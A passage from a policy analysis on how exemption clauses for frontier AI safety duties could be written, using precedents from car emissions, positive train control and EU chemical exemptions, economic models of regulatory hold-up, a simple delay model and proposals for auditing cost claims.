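The carmakers' case for delay shifted from a claim of technical impracticability to an economic one. In 1973 the main question was whether factories could produce enough working converters. Two years later, the *Science* article reported, research by the EPA and the Academy left little doubt that the full standards were technically feasible. The carmakers now argued mostly about fuel economy, car prices and unemployment in a recession.

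Nitrogen oxides were the hardest pollutant to control. Meeting the original limit of 0.4 grams required a catalyst that did more than burn off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The three-way catalyst eventually solved this by treating all three pollutants together, but it works properly only if sensors and electronic controls keep the air-fuel mixture within a narrow range. Congress loosened the limit to 1.0 gram for 1981 cars, and federal rules did not return to 0.4 until 1994. The industry's claim that it needed more time seems largely true, though the 18-year delay was much longer than it had asked for.

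Honda said in 1975 that its stratified-charge engine could already meet all the original standards, possibly with an added catalyst for nitrogen oxides. Engineers generally thought this engine suitable only for small cars, so when American manufacturers said the technology was unavailable, they partly meant that it was unavailable for the large cars they wanted to sell. The court had anticipated this, and was inclined to agree with the EPA that a narrower choice of models was acceptable as long as the industry could meet basic demand. An AI developer that cannot secure its planned product might likewise be able to secure a smaller model or serve fewer customers safely.

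A company can also make its own claim of impracticability true by neglecting research. Chrysler spent 10–16% as much as GM and Ford on emission controls, which led some observers to suspect it of stalling. The good-faith condition could have dealt with this, but in its 1972 refusal the EPA expressly declined to decide whether any company had failed to meet that condition.

### Positive train control

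Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train whose driver misses a signal, exceeds the speed limit or enters a stretch of track under repair. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules. Its *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) traces the need for positive train control to a 1969 collision in Darien, Connecticut, that killed four people. The NTSB began recommending work on automatic train control in 1970.

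Cost kept positive train control voluntary for decades. In 2004 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) told Congress that the system's costs outweighed its direct safety benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. A 2005 train collision, which released chlorine gas that killed nine people, helped prompt a 2007 bill that would have required the system in some circumstances. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Five weeks later President Bush signed a law requiring the system by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

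Railways soon sought relief, and some of it came from narrowing the rule's scope. Companies could reroute dangerous chemicals and so avoid equipping certain lines, and in 2012 the FRA accepted changes that removed an estimated 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles. That year the Senate also approved one-year extensions for any railway that had made a good-faith effort but could not finish in time, but Congress dropped them from the final bill. In 2013 GAO suggested a similar power to grant extensions case by case, which Congress did not adopt either.

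By September 2015 it was too late for most railways. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) covers interviews with 29 of them. Twenty expected to finish one to five years late and three could not give a date. Only five expected to have the system working on their own tracks by the deadline. (The remaining railway did not have to install it, because its trains ran slowly.)

Their reasons were mostly technical and specific:

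- The system had more than 20 major components, many of which suppliers had to invent for the purpose.
- A central part of the version that the largest railways had chosen was repeatedly late.
- Small railways struggled to buy equipment because there were few suppliers.
- Trains from different companies share tracks, so their systems had to work together. One freight railway had to decide whether each of 260 other operators on its lines needed the equipment.

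These obstacles make it credible that most railways could not finish by 2015. But the FRA could not easily tell which railways had tried hard. Their annual reports did not consistently describe the difficulties they faced, and the FRA set up a task force to collect better data only in May 2015, seven months before the deadline.

In October 2015, Congress extended every railway's deadline to the end of 2018, after what Transport Topics' *US Regulators Warn Railroads About New Safety Deadline* describes as aggressive lobbying. The U.S. Department of Transportation explains that the FRA also had to grant a railway up to two more years if it met certain criteria. Under the U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems*, for example, the railway had to have installed all its hardware, acquired the radio spectrum it needed and trained its staff by the 2018 deadline.

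Those conditions improved on the first extension because an inspector could count radios, so the FRA did not have to guess whether anyone was acting in good faith. Under the U.S. Congress' *Section 1302 of Public Law 114-73*, a railway that had told the department it was ready for review also kept its extra time until the department ruled. By September 2018 only one passenger railway had applied, according to GAO (2018), although the FRA had indicated in July that all of them might. In February 2019, NTSB member Jennifer Homendy told CNN (2019) that there should be no more extensions.

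The railways finished installing the equipment in 2020, after 12 years and about $15 billion. Carrier Management (2023) puts the equipped network at about 58,000 miles. The railways' complaints about cost were also accurate, as the FRA itself had estimated $14 billion in 2018.

The NTSB's final count lists 154 accidents that the system could have prevented, which killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*. That is an average of six deaths a year since 1969. At that rate, a five-year delay would lead to about 30 deaths, though the true number should be lower because railways were switching the system on in stages. *Trains*, a railway magazine, argues that the NTSB's figures significantly understate the problem.

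The same count helps to explain why regulators hesitated for so long. If each death prevented is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $60 million a year, or $1.5 billion over 25 years, which is a tenth of the cost. Counting avoided injuries, property damage and chemical spills would narrow the gap but probably not close it. The system would probably have failed the test in the US nuclear backfit rule, and its cost would have been near the limit under British law with a disproportion factor of 10. Congress still required the system after several serious accidents, which suggests that legislators may give cost claims less weight once AI has caused serious harm.

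### Exemptions for chemicals in Europe

The EU's RoHS Directive restricts lead, mercury and several other hazardous substances in electrical and electronic equipment. The European Commission can exempt a use if replacing the substance is "scientifically or technically impracticable", if the substitutes are unreliable, or if they would do more harm than good to health and the environment. A manufacturer that wants to renew an exemption must apply at least 18 months before it expires, and the exemption then stays valid until the Commission decides.

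The Commission can take years to decide whether to renew an exemption. Several exemptions for lead in alloys and solders were due to expire in July 2021, so manufacturers had to request renewals by January 2020. The Commission published its decisions in November 2025. Companies could therefore keep using lead for more than four years after the original expiry date, whether or not a substitute existed for their product.

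Under Article 60(4) of REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals, the Commission may authorise a use of some of the most dangerous substances if the applicant shows that its socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The first condition counts the product's benefits, as in pattern (d), but the second means that even large benefits cannot justify a use if there is a suitable alternative. A company that applies in time can keep using the substance until the Commission decides, even after the date the ban would otherwise begin.

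Manufacturers use chromium trioxide, a carcinogen, for chrome plating. In 2015, a group of suppliers applied for authorisation on behalf of many users. The ban began in September 2017, but the Commission did not grant the authorisation until December 2020, so the users relied on a pending application for more than three years. In April 2023, the European Court of Justice annulled much of the authorisation.

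The applicants may have been right even though the decisions were slow. Some aircraft parts, for example, need coatings that engineers have struggled to replace. But a stay this long gives applicants with weak claims the same relief as those with strong ones. By contrast, the EPA had 60 days to decide on the carmakers' applications and met that limit in 1972.

### Predicted and actual costs

Vinyl chloride is a well-known case of an industry wrongly claiming that it could not meet a safety rule. Factories use this gas to make PVC plastic, and in 1974 doctors linked it to a rare liver cancer in workers. OSHA cut the permitted exposure from 500 parts per million to 1. Manufacturers said they could not reach that level and predicted plant closures and heavy job losses. Within a few years they had largely complied, partly by finding better ways to remove leftover gas from the plastic, and the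 industry kept growing.

OSHA's rule also protected workers if the manufacturers were right. Where engineering controls could not reach the limit, employers had to get as close as they could and give workers respirators.

In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of Congress, examined OSHA's vinyl chloride standard and several others. It found that firms had often complied more cheaply than OSHA predicted, because they modernised their processes or used methods that OSHA had not studied closely. Under the cotton dust standard, the subject of the 1981 Supreme Court case, for example, mills replaced old machinery with cleaner, faster equipment.

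The evidence on car emissions is less one-sided. For the 1981 standards, the EPA predicted an extra cost of $388 per car compared with 1979, while GM predicted $529 and Ford $596, all in 2002 dollars. Chen and colleagues cite an EPA comparison in which the agency's forecasts were within 20% of the actual costs, while the manufacturers' ranged from 50% too low to 140% too high. The EPA was assessing its own work there, but Chen and colleagues also conclude that regulators typically underestimated costs, while carmakers typically overestimated them and made larger errors. Industry forecasts for cleaner petrol were worse, in some cases two to four times the actual price increase.

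The best-known systematic study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), compared predicted with actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace rules. The predicted total cost was too high for 12 of the rules, just under half, and too low for six. For the other seven, the prediction was about right or the evidence was unclear.

Total cost is also a misleading measure, because it can fall when a rule achieves less than expected. Suppose a regulator expects factories to remove 1,000 tonnes of pollution at $1,000 a tonne, for a total of $1 million. If they remove only 600 tonnes at that price, the total is $600,000. The forecast then looks about 67% too high, even though the cost per tonne was correct and the factories removed 40% less pollution than expected. Harrington and colleagues found that errors of this kind often explained the overestimates.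 The journal version of their study, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), traces the errors partly to incomplete compliance.

Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed under EPA and OSHA rules were too low about as often as they were too high. Costs were most clearly overestimated for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, because firms could choose the cheapest method and often found one that nobody had anticipated. A law that specifies what AI developers' security must achieve, but lets them choose how, might also lead them to cheaper methods than forecast.

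Later work mostly agrees that predicted costs tend to be too high. A review of ten surveys comparing predicted and actual costs found that predictions were too high in a majority of cases in every survey. Benefit estimates can be wrong too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarises later reviews by Resources for the Future, a research group, of 22 regulations or requirements. Regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten by at least 25% and underestimated those of six. A regulator that halves every industry cost estimate because past estimates were exaggerated should therefore be just as sceptical of its own estimate of the safety benefit.

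### Why past rules may look too cheap

Researchers can measure actual costs only for rules that took effect. If firms persuade regulators to drop the truly impracticable requirements, those that remain will be easier to meet than the average proposal.

Suppose regulators propose 20 measures and firms call all of them unaffordable. The claim is true of ten. The regulators drop eight of those ten and, by mistake, two of the affordable ones. A researcher who later studies the ten surviving rules finds that firms exaggerated in eight cases, or 80%, although they exaggerated in only half of the 20 proposals.

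Delay can also make an early cost forecast look exaggerated, since some of the later savings may exist only because the regulator waited. Carmakers met the hydrocarbon limit in 1980, after five more years of research and with better electronics, so their success is weak evidence that they could have met it in 1975. Chen and colleagues also cite research showing that compliance costs were extremely high just after a new standard, when manufacturers had to buy tools for temporary solutions, and fell once better designs arrived.

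Regulators may also correct underestimates of cost more often than overestimates, because companies have reason to complain about an underestimate before the rule is final but no reason to point out an overestimate. Estimates can also be too high because some agencies deliberately estimate the maximum cost rather than the most likely one, or because a rule becomes weaker after the agency publishes its estimate.

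Selection can also work in the industry's favour, because when a regulator accepts a false claim and drops a measure, nobody discovers how cheap the measure would have been. The NRC never required radiation filters after Fukushima, so the United States has no record of what fitting them to 31 reactors would have cost. If the EPA had waived the need for converters everywhere for 1975, and petrol had stayed cheap, GM's statement that they were out of the question might still look like a reasonable engineering judgement.

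## Does letting a substantial benefit override cost prevent delay or invite it?

A benefit override requires a firm to carry out an expensive safety measure if the measure would substantially reduce risk. The override should shorten delay if the firm must comply while the authority considers its exemption request, because the firm then gains nothing by prolonging the dispute. It can lengthen delay if a request suspends the duty to comply and the authority has to prove the benefit. None of the frontier AI laws and bills described earlier contains such a clause, so the evidence comes from economic models and other industries.

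### Why an override could prevent delay

A firm usually decides well before a deadline whether to pay for research that would make compliance cheaper. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $400 million with today's methods, and $100 million of research would reduce that to $150 million. A developer that does the research spends $250 million in all and gets no exemption, since it can no longer claim that the safeguard is unaffordable. A developer that skips the research has a chance q of an exemption, so on average it spends

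(1 − q) × $400 million

If an exemption application has a 50% chance of success, skipping the research costs the developer $200 million on average and is the better choice. If an override lowers that chance to 10%, skipping costs $360 million on average, so the developer does the research. An override therefore doesn't have to defeat every application to change the developer's choice. With these invented figures, it only has to bring the chance of success below 37.5%.

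An override also depends on how much harm the safeguard would prevent, which the developer can't easily change. A developer can keep a safeguard expensive by neglecting to work on it, and under an ordinary cost-benefit test that expense strengthens the developer's case for an exemption. But neglect doesn't reduce the harm a thief could do with the model's weights, so it doesn't help the developer avoid an override.

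Legislators could instead excuse only firms that have made a good-faith effort, as Congress did for carmakers in 1970. Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005), in *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, explain why such conditions are hard to enforce. Outsiders may see that a firm has invested too little but be unable to prove it in court, particularly when the investment is in research. The firm can always claim it lacked the expertise to achieve more. An authority applying an override can ignore the firm's effort and consider only how much risk the safeguard would remove.

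### How firms profit from not investing

Gersbach and Glazer (1999) point out in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* that many environmental rules work only if firms first make irreversible investments that lower the cost of compliance. A firm that expects such a rule can force the regulator to abandon it by refusing to invest, a problem economists call regulatory hold-up.

Yao (1988) applied game theory to the car industry in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*. According to Puller's (2006) summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Yao argued that an industry that decides jointly how much to invest will invest too little if the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance and does not know how much the industry could achieve.

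Puller's own model shows that firms can gain from holding back even when they have no secrets. It has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a standard that may be too expensive with existing technology.
2. Firms decide how much to spend on making compliance cheaper.
3. The regulator looks at the results and resets the standard to whatever is best for society at the new cost.
4. The firms compete to sell their products.

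The third step causes the trouble. A regulator that sees cheap compliance will tighten the standard, so a firm's successful research brings it a heavier duty. Puller calls this the ratchet effect. Competition works against it, because a firm that can comply cheaply may welcome a tighter standard that hurts its rivals more. In the model, each firm does research up to the point where

lower own costs + higher costs for rivals = tighter standard + help to rivals + research spending

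Each term is the effect of a little more research on the firm's profit, with the gains on the left and the losses on the right. Puller calculated the outcome for a monopolist and for two competing firms:

| Market | Regulator can commit to its first standard | Pollution per unit that the standard removes | Research, in the model's units | Share of the possible gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
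| One firm | Yes | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm | No | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms | Yes | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms | No | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

A monopolist that expects the regulator to reconsider does no research. An override partly commits the regulator in advance, since it prevents the regulator from relaxing the most valuable measures because of their cost. These results suggest that an override would matter most where developers act together or one has no close rival. Breitscheidel and Gersbach cite an account of a "cartel of silence" among engineers, who prevented tighter regulation by not revealing what was possible.

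Firms have sometimes supported strict rules that they could meet more easily than their competitors. DuPont invested more than $400 million in substitutes for CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and supported international limits on them. Smaller manufacturers were far behind in developing substitutes. Frontier AI also has several competing companies, and one with unusually good security might support a demanding rule for the same reason.

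That incentive depends on each firm keeping most of the benefit of its research. When Puller let at least four-fifths of each firm's technology reach its rival, both firms stopped doing research, and on his figures the share of the possible gain fell from 99% to about 91%. AI safeguards may spread just as easily, since other companies have introduced misuse classifiers similar to Anthropic's. The incentive can also weaken when one firm is stronger than the other. In some of Puller's cases, the stronger firm hardly invests because it expects the regulator to lower the standard to keep the weaker firm competitive, as the regulator then does.

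Puller warns that his results are sensitive to the functions and numbers he chose. His model also assumes that a firm can meet any standard at some price, so it applies to economic impracticability but barely to a safeguard that nobody knows how to build.

Breitscheidel and Gersbach propose using the rivalry between firms to encourage investment. If one firm invests and the other does not, the second pays a tax that subsidizes the first. Both may then invest to avoid financing a competitor. In their model, the tax can persuade both firms to invest when they compete by choosing how much to produce, but only one when they compete on price. An AI law could similarly charge a developer for its exemption and pay the money to rivals that comply.

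Gersbach and Glazer find that an emissions tax alone may not solve the hold-up problem, but that tradeable permits can. Permits suit pollution better than the security of model weights, because one developer's extra security does not make up for the theft of another's model.

### Would firms believe the threat?

An override changes investment only if firms expect the authority to use it. If no developer has done the research and the safeguard doesn't exist, the authority can enforce the override only by stopping the product. It may then back down, or the legislature may step in, as Congress did for the carmakers in 1977.

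The car industry's history gives some support to both sides. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the emission standards with a 1969 airbag mandate and argues that how regulators implement such rules strongly affects whether new technology appears. GM and Ford invested heavily in emission controls, according to a book chapter quoted in *Regulator credibility*. The chapter also cites an earlier suggestion by Gerard and Lave that Chrysler may have held back because it did not expect regulators to enforce the law. GM and Ford may therefore have found the same statute credible when Chrysler did not.

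*Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (2007) uses patent applications to measure how carmakers responded to emission standards enacted between 1970 and 1998. Patent data cannot show how much more the carmakers would have invented if they had expected no reprieve from the standards.

However, *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that in some contexts the best policy is a credible chance of regulation rather than a guarantee. An authority might therefore keep developers investing even if it sometimes granted an exemption it could have refused, but not if developers had seen it give way every time a large company was in difficulty.

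### Why an override could invite delay

If a substantial benefit can override cost, a developer can also dispute whether the benefit is substantial. The authority then has to estimate how much the safeguard would reduce the risk of an event that may never have happened, as well as settle whether compliance is possible and what it costs. In the filtered-vent case, estimates of the damage from a reactor accident varied widely, even though engineers understand reactors much better than they understand AI models.

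The developer also holds most of the evidence, such as internal test results, and it can choose which results to emphasise or can propose another study. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), an analysis of American health and safety standards, shows that companies use scientific information to obtain the rules they prefer. Companies sometimes prefer stricter standards for their own products, so the evidence they present does not always support leniency.

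While a hardship exemption gives the firm seeking it a reason not to invent a cheap safeguard, an override may also discourage firms from finding out how dangerous their models are. A firm that hasn't found out can truthfully say that nobody has shown a substantial benefit. GovAI's researchers noted that Anthropic's earlier policy similarly discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

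This matters most if the authority has to prove the benefit. Once the developer shows that a safeguard is too expensive, the authority must show that it would greatly reduce risk, using evidence that the developer mostly controls. If there is little evidence, the exemption stands. The override then becomes another test the authority must pass before it can require the safeguard, much like the test in the US nuclear backfit rule. It would reverse few exemptions and could make every application take longer.

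If developers have to prove that the benefit is small, one with reassuring test results has a reason to disclose them, and one that avoided testing has a weak case. An automatic stay would remove much of the pressure to test and disclose results, because developers could take their time.

Regulators can also collect evidence themselves. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the EPA did its own technological assessments from 1972 to 1975 to decide whether carmakers deserved more time. An AI regulator with its own testers would depend less on developers, although it would still need access to their models and records.

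Rivals can supply evidence too, but they have their own motives. Puller recounts that in June 1991 the oil company Unocal told California's air regulator that refiners could make cleaner petrol relatively cheaply, but did not mention that it had applied for a patent. The regulator's new standard overlapped with critical parts of the patent, and courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed it. An AI developer that tells a regulator how cheap a safeguard is might also own the rights to it.

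### An illustrative model of delay

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the stay. Let R be the months an authority takes to review a request, p the chance that it grants an exemption, and G the exemption's length in months. If the request suspends the duty, the expected period of non-compliance is

R + pG

If a review takes 6 months and has a 50% chance of granting a 12-month exemption, the expected delay is 6 + 0.5 × 12, or 12 months. If an override cuts that chance to 10% but adds x months of argument about the benefit, the expected delay becomes 6 + x + 0.1 × 12, or 7.2 + x months. The override therefore shortens the delay only if the argument adds less than 4.8 months.

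Without a stay, the developer has to comply during the review, so only the exemption itself adds delay. The override then cuts the expected delay from 6 months to 1.2, however long the review takes.

| | No override | Override adding 3 months of review | Override adding 8 months of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request suspends the duty | 12 months | 10.2 months | 15.2 months |
| Duty stays in force | 6 months | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |

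If a stay suspends the requirement during review, an override reduces delay only when the review time it adds is less than the fall in the chance of an exemption (p) multiplied by the exemption's length (G). An override is therefore most useful where authorities grant long exemptions freely. If the authority has to prove the benefit and the override lowers the chance of a 12-month exemption only from 50% to 40%, an extra 1.2 months of review cancels the gain.

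All the numbers are invented, and the model makes several assumptions:

- The developer applies once, on the day the duty begins.
- An exemption starts on the day of the decision.
- A developer that loses complies immediately, without suing or needing time to build anything.
- The override affects only the chance of success and the length of the review.
- Every month of non-compliance does equal harm.

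The assumption about what the override affects leaves out the main argument for the override, that some developers would invest in compliance and never apply for an exemption. Suppose six developers would apply without an override, with an expected delay of 12 months each, or 72 months in total. If an override adds six months to each review, each applicant's expected delay rises to 13.2 months. But if one of the six decides not to apply, the total falls to 66 months.

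But when an application brings an automatic stay, even a hopeless one is worth filing, and the override encourages the weak applications it was supposed to deter. A developer that is certain to lose gets six months of relief without an override and 6 + x months with one. If complying costs it $10 million a month and the override adds three months of argument, the longer stay saves it $30 million, less its legal fees.

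Assuming that safeguards prevent equal harm makes the override look worse than it is. Suppose a developer asks for relief from two safeguards, one of which prevents $100 million of expected harm a month and the other $5 million. With a stay and no override, the expected delay to each is 12 months, and the expected harm is $1.26 billion. Adding an override lengthens both reviews by three months, but the authority now always refuses relief from the first safeguard, while the chance of relief from the second stays at 50%. The expected delays become 9 and 15 months. The total is still 24 months, but the expected harm falls to $975 million because less of the delay falls on the safeguard that prevents more harm.

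### Exemptions and the pace of AI

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government. In May 2026, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on the length of cybersecurity tasks, measured in human expert time, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using METR's results.

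Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives a doubling time of roughly four months for the length of task that AI models can complete, compared with seven months in an earlier period. At that rate, a one-year variance spans three doublings. If the best models could complete a one-hour task when the variance began, they could complete an eight-hour task when it ended.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in task length in a year |
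|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 4 months | 3 | 8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.6 | 5.9 times |
| Anthropic, earlier trend | 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |

The trend may not continue. AISI writes that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and it has few human timings for them. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both newer than its February estimate, exceeded the trend, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration. AISI also limited how much text the models could process on each task, which made the results comparable but understated the models' abilities.

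Task length is also an imperfect measure of danger. AISI's results do not show how well models would attack defended systems in the real world, so an eightfold increase in task length does not mean eight times the risk. But the results suggest that, even at the slower rates, an authority's estimate of a safeguard's benefit could become outdated within a year, and a benefit that was too small to trigger an override might become large enough.

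Fast progress also makes a long review less useful. The delay model's break-even figure, 4.8 months of added argument, is longer than one doubling at Anthropic's rate. The developer's evidence of hardship can become outdated if AI makes compliance cheaper, as O'Keefe and Frazier predict.

### When the benefit is the product's own

A clause that lets a substantial product benefit override a safety duty gives the developer of a valuable model less reason to invest in compliance, because the model becomes easier to excuse. If the clause raises the chance of an exemption from 50% to 90%, a developer in the opening example expects to pay $40 million by skipping the research, compared with $250 million for doing the research and complying.

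In the delay model, the same change raises the expected delay from 12 months to 16.8 with a stay, and from 6 to 10.8 without one. Any extra time spent arguing about the product's value lengthens the delay under a stay further. Unlike an override based on safety benefit, an override based on product value cannot shorten delay in the model, because it makes exemptions more likely.

A developer can also increase the model's benefit while the duty is suspended. It could offer the model cheaply to hospitals, banks and government offices, then argue for more delay because they could no longer manage without it.

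Supporters of such a clause can fairly reply that delaying a useful model also harms people. If a model speeds up the search for new medicines, some patients may die because a safeguard postponed its release. But the relevant loss is only the benefit lost to the safeguard. Suppose a model would provide $5 billion of benefits evenly over one year, and a safeguard would postpone its release by a month. If that month's benefits are never recovered, the loss is about $417 million, or less if users can turn to another model in the meantime. A clause that counts the full $5 billion exaggerates the cost of the safeguard at least twelvefold.

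## How could an exemption clause for frontier AI be written?

An exemption clause that was hard to use as a delaying tactic would excuse a developer from one specific requirement for a few months, keep other protections in place and require the developer to prove its case. It would accept claims of technical impracticability more readily than claims about cost. Each of these choices will sometimes hurt a developer whose claim is true.

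### Which duties and which excuses?

The authority should never be able to waive the duties to report incidents, make truthful statements, give examiners access and obey emergency orders. These duties place little burden on developers, and without them the authority could not judge requests for exemption from other duties.

It is harder to decide whether a level of protection belongs on that list. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law, would have a regulator set minimum standards in regular cycles. The regulator could relax a technical detail as safety science advanced, but could never leave the public with lower safety margins than in the previous cycle. It would consider what developers have already achieved when setting the minimum, but could require something no developer has yet done.

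A drafter who also wants an exemption could split the standard. The authority could never waive protections that at least one developer already has, but it could consider requests about anything stricter. This makes the guaranteed minimum lower. It also gives the first developer to achieve something a reason to keep quiet, because its success would permanently bind every developer, including itself. (Puller's model of the car industry contains the same ratchet effect.)

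The narrowest clause would exempt developers only when compliance is technically impracticable. This rule is easy to enforce, but developers would have to comply even when a requirement achieves almost nothing. A drafter could also allow exemptions based on cost, using a fixed threshold such as a safeguard costing more than ten times the harm it would prevent. The developer's finances and the product's value would not count. A benefit override would then rule out the cost exemption if the safeguard would substantially reduce a catastrophic risk.

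"Substantially" needs a definition that doesn't require anyone to guess the probability of a catastrophe. One option is to use test results. If a model has crossed a danger threshold and the safeguard protects against that danger, the authority would presume that the safeguard has a substantial benefit until the developer proved otherwise. This presumption would be only as reliable as the thresholds, and Anthropic has had to revise its threshold for automated research twice in 2026.

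A rival's success with a safeguard shows that it is practicable, but a rival's careless release may make the safeguard pointless. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable model is publicly available for download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But a single release then removes the duty for every weaker model, and a model that is weaker overall may still be better at designing viruses. A clause should therefore compare models on the particular dangerous capability. It should not accept the claim that careless rivals make a safeguard unaffordable, because a uniform rule binds those rivals too and largely removes the problem.

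### Auditing a claim of cost

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) examines laws that apply only above a threshold of spending or computing. A developer can stay below such a threshold by counting only part of what it spent or computed. For example, DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, but left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that it used to train V3. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to count everything technical that a project used, including abandoned experiments.

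A developer claiming hardship has the opposite incentive, to make the safeguard look expensive. It will include as many costs as it can, and a rule to count everything would help it do so. The authority should count only the extra cost, which is what the developer would spend with the safeguard minus what it would spend without it.

Suppose a developer says that secure servers would cost it $300 million:

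| Item | Claimed | Extra cost | Why the auditor reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with encryption chips | $150 million | $50 million | The developer would have spent $100 million on ordinary servers |
| Adapting the model to them | $60 million | $20 million | Two-thirds of the work made the product faster |
| Computing for monitoring | $50 million | $25 million | The claim uses the price customers pay, twice the developer's own cost |
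| Security staff | $20 million | $20 million | No reduction |
| Delayed sales | $20 million | $5 million | Most customers bought later |
| Total | $300 million | $120 million | |

If the servers would prevent $20 million of expected harm, the claimed cost is 15 times the benefit and the audited cost is six times. With a limit of ten times, the exemption would apply under the claimed cost but not the audited cost, so the outcome depends on which costs are counted.

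A developer has reason to price its computing low when it wants to stay below a spending threshold and high when it claims hardship. Requiring the same prices in every report would prevent some of this, but it wouldn't prevent "safetywashing", in which a developer presents work on a model's capabilities as safety work. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave pure safety work out of the threshold count, so mislabeling capabilities work lowers the reported total. In a hardship claim, it raises the reported cost of the safeguard. Because mislabeling helps the developer in both cases, an outsider has to check how the work is classified.

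Casper and colleagues recommend itemised, auditable reports that justify each estimate and exclusion. They also recommend separate thresholds for money and computing, because comparing the two can reveal errors in either. An auditor could make the same comparison when checking an exemption claim. If the claimed cost of monitoring doubles while the computing stays the same, the developer has probably changed the price it uses for computing. Casper and colleagues' method leaves out labour, operations and hardware purchases, so an authority would have to extend it to judge claims about the cost of security.

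### Proof, waiting and expiry

The developer should have the burden of proof because it holds most of the evidence. A safety case likewise starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. The ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, seems enough for deciding whether a part is available, because suppliers can confirm availability. A drafter could require clear and convincing evidence, a stricter American standard, to rebut the presumption of a substantial benefit. Some honest developers would then fail to rebut it because nobody has invented a decisive test.

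An automatic stay encourages weak applications, as in the delay model, but without a stay, a developer that cannot comply must either break the law or stop. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require a developer to halt further development or deployment if it and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, until they settle the dispute.

A drafter could instead treat new and existing models differently. The developer would hold back a new model during the review but could keep an existing one running under interim safeguards, such as serving only vetted users and keeping fewer copies of the weights. If the request failed, penalties would run from the filing date, so a developer with a weak claim would lose money by waiting. Some new models would reach users later.

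The EU Code already lets a provider submit its report on a new model up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. The provider must immediately supply an interim report that explains why the risks are acceptable.

An exemption can end on a set date or after a specified change. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months, so even a six-month exemption may cover a much more capable model by the end. The sample safety case from Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvements from better prompting and software, plus a set amount of further training. Beyond those limits, the developer must write a new safety case. An exemption could similarly end after six months or when the model materially improves, whichever comes first.

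Short exemptions mean more paperwork, but probably a manageable amount. The drafters of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5–15 companies would have to follow it, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If each filed four requests a year, the authority would have to decide 20 to 60.

### Publication, decision and appeal

Publishing a petition about weight security in full would show thieves where to attack, but keeping it all secret would prevent anyone from challenging it. Biofuel producers who oppose refinery exemptions face roughly the latter problem. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a rule for risk reports that would also suit petitions. A developer could withhold trade secrets and details that would compromise safety or security, but would have to say what kind of information it had removed. An independent evaluator would see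 the full text and comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate. The authority could publish the remaining details once the developer had fixed the weakness.

An agency, a verifier or a court could decide an exemption request. Google has proposed another kind of body, the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* describes it as funded by industry, supervised by a federal agency and governed by independent and industry representatives. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Frazier and Walker (2026) discuss its resemblance to FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. The organisation would pay competitive salaries to attract specialists, which agencies find difficult. But if it also ruled on exemptions, companies represented on its board might approve one another's requests, or block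 a competitor's.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would let private verifiers check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework is adequate. If exemptions worked the same way, a verifier would report on the facts of a petition and an agency would decide whether to grant it. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Bullock describes pressure on auditors to compete by causing their customers the least trouble, and Anthropic's approach would reduce that pressure.

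An agency may still give in to a president who wants to help a company, so someone other than the developer needs a right to appeal. Appeals by members of the public may fail for the same reason as the van driver's challenge to Aurora's waiver, but state attorneys general and rivals that have paid to comply would probably have a stronger case. Some rivals would appeal just to slow a competitor. The court would have to rule within weeks, or a six-month exemption could end before the appeal was decided.

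### Replacing a method with one that protects as well

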